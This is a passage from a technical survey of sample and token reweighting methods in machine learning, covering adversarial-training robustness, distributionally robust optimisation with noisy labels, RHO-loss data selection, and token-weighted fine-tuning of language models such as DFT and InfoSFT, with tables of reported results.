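*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used a modified attack that multiplies the model's logits by a constant before computing the gradient. The constant doesn't change any prediction, yet accuracy under attack fell substantially. Much of the robustness measured earlier therefore came from PGD missing successful changes.

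Rescaling the logits can strengthen a PGD attack by focusing it on the wrong class that is easiest to reach. When PGD increases the cross-entropy loss, it pushes up each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose there are ten classes, with a logit of 1 for the correct class, 0.8 for the closest competitor and 0 for the other eight. Only 22% of the push goes to the competitor, and the rest is spread over classes that are much harder to reach. If the attack multiplies the logits by 10, the competitor receives 99.7%. GAIRAT may be particularly vulnerable because it gives little weight to images far from the boundary, so training does less to widen the gaps between their logits.

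*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* later reported that this problem isn't limited to one attack, and that weighted models can be less robust than unweighted ones when the test attack differs from the training attack. An image that is safe from one attack may be vulnerable to another, so giving it a small weight can remove protection the model still needs. The paper instead proposes weighting each image and its altered copies against each other, without reducing any image's total weight.

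## When is it better to give unlikely samples less weight?

Giving unlikely samples less weight helps when many of them have wrong labels, or when a pretrained model already does the task well and training on unlikely samples would mostly disrupt what it has learned. It hurts when the unlikely samples contain what the model still has to learn.

### How wrong labels take over a worst-case loss

Suppose 2% of the labels in a training set are wrong and these samples have the highest losses. A rule that trains only on the worst 5% of samples, such as CVaR at α = 0.05, then gives 2/5 = 40% of the weight to mislabelled samples, compared with 2% under ERM. Their share would be 20% at α = 0.1 and 100% at α = 0.02, so lowering α to protect smaller groups makes the problem worse. These figures are upper limits, because some correctly labelled samples usually have high losses too.

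In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found this sensitivity in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Two forms of DRO, CVaR and the χ² version, were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Five times, they trained an ERM model and removed the 200 samples with the highest losses, about a fifth of the data in total. Both forms of DRO trained stably and did well on the remaining samples. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels then hurt DRO badly but ERM only slightly.

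Some of the removed samples may have been correct. ERM correctly predicts only about 69% of COMPAS test cases, so many of the high losses probably come from people whose outcome can't be predicted from the recorded features. Such cases are as much of a problem for DRO as wrong labels.

DORO modifies DRO by first discarding the fraction ε of samples with the highest loss in each batch, then applying DRO to the rest. In the example above, ε = 0.02 would remove all the mislabeled samples and no others. The published algorithm rounds the number of discarded samples down, so at ε = 0.005 it discards nothing from batches of fewer than 200.

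The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. Zhai and colleagues used 16 overlapping groups for CelebA and CivilComments, so these figures aren't comparable with the usual ones for those datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ² DRO | χ² DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

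DORO improves on DRO in every case, though most of the gains on the two larger datasets are within the confidence intervals. DORO also has an extra setting to tune, and Zhai and colleagues tuned all methods with group labels.

Discarding the highest losses can also discard the rare samples that DRO is supposed to protect. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so ε = 0.01 could remove nearly all of it if its losses were the highest. In a test with α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and then fell. Zhai and colleagues suspect that 0.5% is the true noise level, but accuracy could also have fallen because DORO started to remove useful rare samples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filtering can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated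 data.

### Subtracting the loss of a reference model

A second model can help to tell errors from samples worth learning. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, train a small reference model on held-out data and give each training sample the score

reducible holdout loss (RHO-loss) = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

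For each update, the method draws a large random batch and trains only on the highest-scoring tenth. This is an extreme form of weighting, in which every weight is 0 or 1.

Three of the animal photographs from earlier each have a loss of 1.61 under the current model. If the reference model gives "cat" a probability of 0.02 for the dog mislabelled as a cat, its loss on that photograph is 3.91 and the score is −2.30. The reference model can't identify the blurred animal any better than the current model, so that photograph scores 0. The score of the fox photographed at night depends on the held-out data. If they contain enough night photographs for the reference model to give "fox" a probability of 0.6, the score is 1.10 and the photograph is likely to enter the update. If they contain almost none and the probability is 0.2, the fox scores 0, the same as the blurred animal.

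Mindermann and colleagues compared this rule with random selection, which is equivalent to ERM, and with selecting the samples with the highest losses. The table shows final test accuracy in per cent. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, and Clothing-1M contains about a million clothing photographs with labels taken from the web.

| Dataset | Added label noise | Random | Highest loss | RHO-loss |
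|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 85 | 28 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 54 | 42 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 50 | 4 | 60 |
| CINIC-10 | None | 80 | 36 | 83 |
| CINIC-10 | 10% | 78 | 16 | 82 |
| Clothing-1M | None | 70 | 65 | 72 |

On clean CIFAR-10, selecting the samples with the highest loss beat random selection by 3 points. With 10% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of highest-loss selection fell to 28%, while the accuracy of RHO-loss did not fall.

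The CIFAR comparisons give RHO-loss an advantage, because its reference model learns from a held-out half of the data that the other methods never use. On Clothing-1M, the comparison is fairer because the reference model reuses a tenth of the training set. RHO-loss still beat random selection by 2 points of accuracy, and it matched random selection's best accuracy in 2 epochs instead of 50.

Scoring also takes compute. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three steps that require it: training the reference model, running it once over the training set, and computing the current model's loss on every candidate. With ten candidates for each selected sample, the last step takes about 3.3 times as much compute as the update, although other machines can do it in parallel.

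RHO-loss does not favour rare samples in general. In a version of CIFAR-100 where 80 of the 100 classes kept only 6% of their images, selection by loss chose images from these rare classes more often than random selection did, while RHO-loss chose them somewhat less often than random selection. The reference model had seen few such images, so its loss on them was also high, which lowered their RHO-loss scores. Selecting fewer rare images suits a method that aims for low loss on ordinary data. Mindermann and colleagues caution that the method could help or hurt minority groups, and suggest training the reference model on unbiased data if all groups matter equally.

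### Learning the weights of easy, moderate and hard samples

*LiLAW* avoids a reference model and lets the emphasis change during training. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, compute each weight from p_y, the probability of the recorded label, and p_max, the highest probability of any label. The weight is the sum of three terms, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)):

- Easy: σ(a · p_y − p_max)
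- Hard: σ(p_max − b · p_y)
- Moderate: exp(−(d · p_y − p_max)²/2)

After each training batch, one gradient step on a validation batch adjusts a, b and d, subject to a ≥ d ≥ b ≥ 1. The validation labels may contain errors too.

These formulas allow only a narrow range of weights. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0 and another label a probability of 1 (p_y = 0 and p_max = 1), the weight is about 1.61 whatever the values of a, b and d. A perfectly predicted sample has a weight between 1 and 2.5. A suspected label error therefore gets between 0.64 and 1.6 times the weight of a perfectly predicted sample, so LiLAW can only mildly suppress such errors and may even give them more weight.

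On CIFAR-100, Moturu and colleagues found that LiLAW gave no gain with clean labels (80.84% accuracy, compared with 80.85% for ERM) and a gain of 1.35 points when half the labels were wrong. With only the easy and hard terms, the gain at 50% noise was 0.35 points, and no single term improved on ERM. Results on ten medical datasets were mostly positive but uneven. On images of kidney tissue, LiLAW lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with clean labels and raised it from 31.8% to 52.2% at 50% noise. The narrow range of weights makes such a large gain hard to explain. Every weight is at least 1 and the formulas don't normalise the weights, so some of the gain may come from larger updates.

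### The size of an update in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning continues a pretrained language model's training on example responses. The model predicts a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and ordinary fine-tuning gives every token's loss a weight of 1. The updates still differ in size. If z_y is the logit of the correct token and p its probability, the loss is

−log p = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp zⱼ

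and its derivative with respect to z_y is p − 1. Gradient descent therefore raises the correct token's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the loss has a weight of p, which training treats as a constant, the amount is proportional to p(1 − p).

| Probability of the correct token | Ordinary loss, 1 − p | Loss weighted by p, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
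| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the unlikely token about twice the update of the token at 0.5. Weighting by p gives it about a twenty-fifth.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this weighting Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). It does the opposite of focal loss, which shrinks the loss of well-predicted samples. Stopping the gradient through the weight is essential because otherwise the derivative of −p · log p would change sign at p = 1/e ≈ 0.37, and training would lower the probability of correct tokens that are already below that value.

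Wu and colleagues motivate DFT by comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own responses and receives a reward for good ones. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same expected gradient as sampling a response from the model and giving a reward of 1/p if it matches the example. They argue that this reward becomes too large for unlikely responses, and that multiplying by p cancels it. The equivalence is correct, but the model samples the matching response with probability p, which already cancels the 1/p in the expectation. The table above shows that the ordinary update to the correct logit never exceeds 1. The experiments are therefore better evidence for DFT than this argument.

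Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

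### Why DFT concentrates on common tokens

Some of DFT's gain comes from making the model's output less random. DFT has the same gradient as the loss −p, so it maximises the average probability of the correct token. Suppose two continuations follow the same text in 60% and 40% of the data. If the model gives them probabilities a and 1 − a, the average is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a), which is highest at a = 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would learn 0.6 and 0.4, while DFT eventually gives the less common continuation a probability of zero.

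*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeatedly giving unlikely samples less weight sharpens the learned probabilities, assuming idealised steps that each fully optimise the current weighted loss. Suppose two continuations make up 60% and 40% of the data, and the model starts by giving them equal probability. Each step multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the more common continuation reaches a probability of 0.98 after ten steps. Giving high-loss text more weight has the opposite effect and flattens the learned probabilities.

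Wu and colleagues scored each model on 16 responses sampled from its own probabilities, which penalises a model that spreads its probability widely. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) also tested greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. With greedy decoding, ordinary fine-tuning beat DFT for two of three models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 61.6% to 59.2% and by 24.0% to 15.5%. DFT still led by 12 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so reduced randomness doesn't explain all of its gains.

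### Weights that use entropy or a frozen model

A low probability for the correct token can mean that the model is unsure or that it confidently expects something else. The entropy H of its prediction separates these cases. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, summarise the main token weights:

| Method | Token weight |
|---|---|
| DFT | p |
| ProFit | 1 if p is above a threshold, otherwise 0 |
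| TALR | p^(1/τ), but never below a fixed minimum |
| EAFT | H over the K most likely tokens, divided by log K |
| IDFT | p^exp(−φ), with φ = log p + H |

Suppose p = 0.01. If the model puts almost all its probability on another token and H is 0.1, IDFT's weight is practically zero. If H is 6, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many tokens, the weight is 0.32. EAFT also gives little weight to tokens that conflict with a confident prediction, but its weight depends only on the preceding text and not on which token follows. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, EAFT therefore leads to the same learned probabilities as unweighted training, whereas DFT and IDFT can change them.

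Wang and colleagues identify a feedback loop that occurs when weights are computed from the model being trained. Tokens that start with a high probability get large weights, so training raises their probabilities and weights further, while unlikely tokens have less and less influence. *PriFT* instead computes the weights once from the frozen pretrained model. On three medical question sets, these fixed weights did better than weights from the current model for each selection rule they tested.

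Taking the weights from a frozen model stops the loop but still favours tokens to which that model already gave high probability. Hu and colleagues prove that, with fixed weights, the learned distribution is proportional to the data's probability times the frozen model's. Suppose a correct token appears in 40% of cases and the frozen model gives it a probability of 0.01, while the alternative appears in 60% and gets 0.5. The trained model then gives the first token a probability of only 1.3%, even with unlimited data.

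### Favouring medium confidence

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose a weight that is highest for tokens of medium probability:

w = p · max(0, logit(c) − logit(p)), with logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]

The constant c, set to 0.93, is the average probability that an expert would assign to the correct token. The weight rises from 0.07 at p = 0.01 to 1.29 at p = 0.5, peaks near p = 0.57, and is zero above p = 0.93. Relative to a token at p = 0.5, a token at p = 0.01 gets an update almost three times as large as under DFT, but still far smaller than under the ordinary loss.

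The formula comes from asking which update brings the model closest to the expert's whole distribution, given one example from it. The ideal update would set the token's probability to the expert's probability. The expert's probability is unknown, so InfoSFT uses the average for every token. The proof that InfoSFT beats DFT and ordinary fine-tuning assumes that p is at most c/e², or 0.126 here, so it doesn't cover the medium probabilities where the weight is highest.

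Unlike DFT, InfoSFT does not concentrate probability on the most common token. Its updates balance at probabilities of about 0.63 and 0.37 for the two continuations with shares of 60% and 40%, and at 0.89 and 0.11 for shares of 90% and 10%. Rare continuations therefore keep some probability, although the model may take a long time to learn them.

The table shows results in per cent with greedy decoding. AMC is a set of 83 competition problems. HumanEval tests code generation, and Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the models separately for that task.

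| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 33.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 34.9 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, HumanEval | 40.9 | 43.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 39.8 | 39.9 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 65.2 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 68.9 |
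| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 0.9 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 38.4 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 44.8 |

InfoSFT is best on every mathematics test. On code, it does about as well as DFT with the Qwen models and 3 points better with Llama.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also measured forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions or on using software tools, with several learning rates and one or two epochs, and tracked its average score on code, instruction following and mathematics. On chemistry, InfoSFT gave the highest accuracy on the new task and the best trade-off between that accuracy and earlier abilities. On tool use, the model learned the new task better with ordinary fine-tuning but forgot more. Tool use requires a specialised format that the model rarely produces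 on its own, so the tokens with the smallest InfoSFT weights included some it needed to learn.

### Can token weights undo a bad update?

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, September 2026) argues that token weights can't correct harmful changes that fine-tuning has already made, because methods such as DFT and EAFT never use negative weights. A positive weight raises the correct token's logit and lowers the others, and a weight of zero does nothing, so neither reverses the direction of the update. This is true of a token's direct effect, but tokens share parameters, so changing one token's weight can still alter the predictions for others. A method that avoids a harmful update also has no need to reverse it.

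Their alternative, SCALE, freezes the change produced by ordinary fine-tuning, then learns a factor to multiply it by. The factor varies with the token and the part of the network, and can be negative or greater than 1. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCALE averages 43.6% and DFT 37.5%. However, the paper reports the best of 42 ranges tested for the factor on each set of test benchmarks, so the comparison overstates SCALE's advantage.

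The paper's results for existing methods are more informative. The table shows average scores in per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned separately on mathematics and code. The last column gives scores for general knowledge and reasoning after the mathematics training.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.0 | 39.7 | 43.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.0 | 45.7 | 48.2 |
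| DFT | 34.7 | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| ProFit | 32.7 | 44.2 | 46.4 |
| TALR | 33.9 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| EAFT | 19.8 | 42.1 | 48.4 |

DFT scores almost 15 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics but nearly 6 points lower on code, where it barely improves on the original model. It also ends with lower general ability. EAFT stays close to ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics and general ability. On the two Qwen2.5-Math models, DFT's general scores are about the same as ordinary fine-tuning's or slightly higher, so down-weighting unlikely tokens doesn't consistently increase or reduce forgetting.

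### Does it depend on what the model already knows?

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the best loss depends on how well the pretrained model already predicts the fine-tuning data. It compares the ordinary loss, −log p, with −p, which has the same gradient as DFT.

| Fine-tuning data | Average probability of the correct token before training | Better loss |
|---|---|---|
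| Mathematics | 0.76–0.81 | −p |
| Medical reasoning | About 0.50 | No clear difference |
| Puzzles with words drawn in text characters | About 0.01 | −log p |

On mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, −p raised average accuracy from 22.7% to 36.5%. The ordinary loss without tokens of probability below 0.2 did slightly better, at 38.2%, so the gain seems to come from leaving out the least likely tokens. The three subjects differ in more than familiarity, but Li and colleagues also found that the advantage of −p on mathematics grew with stronger models, which supports their explanation.

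The update formulas give a reason for this. Suppose training changes only the correct token's logit, at the rates derived above. Raising the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 then takes about 1.3 times as long with −p as with the ordinary loss, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as long. So −p slows learning only slightly when a model already gives most correct tokens a reasonable probability, but slows it greatly when the model has to learn something new.

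InfoSFT's tests on long reasoning traces separate knowledge of a subject from familiarity with the text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is good at mathematics, but it rarely produces the format these traces follow. On AMC, ordinary fine-tuning for two epochs raised its accuracy from 43.7% to 52.4%, while InfoSFT raised it to 47.5% and DFT lowered it to 38.1%. The probability the model gives the actual tokens therefore seems to matter more than its skill in the subject.

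Familiarity doesn't fully explain when giving unlikely samples less weight helps. Li and colleagues found that −p also did better on code, but with Qwen3-4B-Base, DFT did worse there than ordinary fine-tuning. Average probability is also a crude measure of familiarity, because a few unlikely tokens can contain most of the new information in an otherwise predictable response.

### What happens to rare but correct samples

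A rare but correct token and a typing error can have the same probability, and DFT then gives them the same small weight. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive a weight that would treat them differently. They study preference data, where people choose the better of two responses and sometimes choose wrongly. To limit the bias from wrong choices, the weight should be proportional to

exp(−λ · η · g)

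where η is the probability that the recorded choice is wrong, g is the size of the token's gradient, and λ sets the strength. If η is zero, the weight isn't reduced at all, however large the gradient. A surprising example therefore deserves less weight only if it is likely to be wrong. In practice η is unknown, and *PORT* replaces the formula with a comparison of the tokens' probabilities, which brings back some of the ambiguity.

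A medical experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much unlikely tokens can contribute. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 examples, using the pretrained model's probabilities to select or weight tokens.

| Tokens used | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 31.4 |
| All, equally weighted | 33.4 |
| Most likely half | 30.6 |
| Least likely half | 35.7 |
| All, weighted by probability | 35.8 |

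Training on only the least likely half of the tokens worked almost as well as weighting by probability and better than weighting all tokens equally. Training on only the most likely half left the model worse than before, so in this case the unlikely tokens contained most of the useful information.

When the data contain an unfamiliar but correct pattern, one option is to train with equal weights first. Sabbaghi and colleagues did this with the reasoning traces, using one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning and then one of InfoSFT. On the AIME 2024 competition, the model solved 50.0% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 43.3% after two ordinary epochs and 26.7% with InfoSFT alone. The competition has only 30 problems, so the lead over ordinary fine-tuning is two problems, and two ordinary epochs did better on AMC. The lead over InfoSFT alone is seven problems, which is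 stronger evidence against down-weighting unfamiliar tokens from the start.
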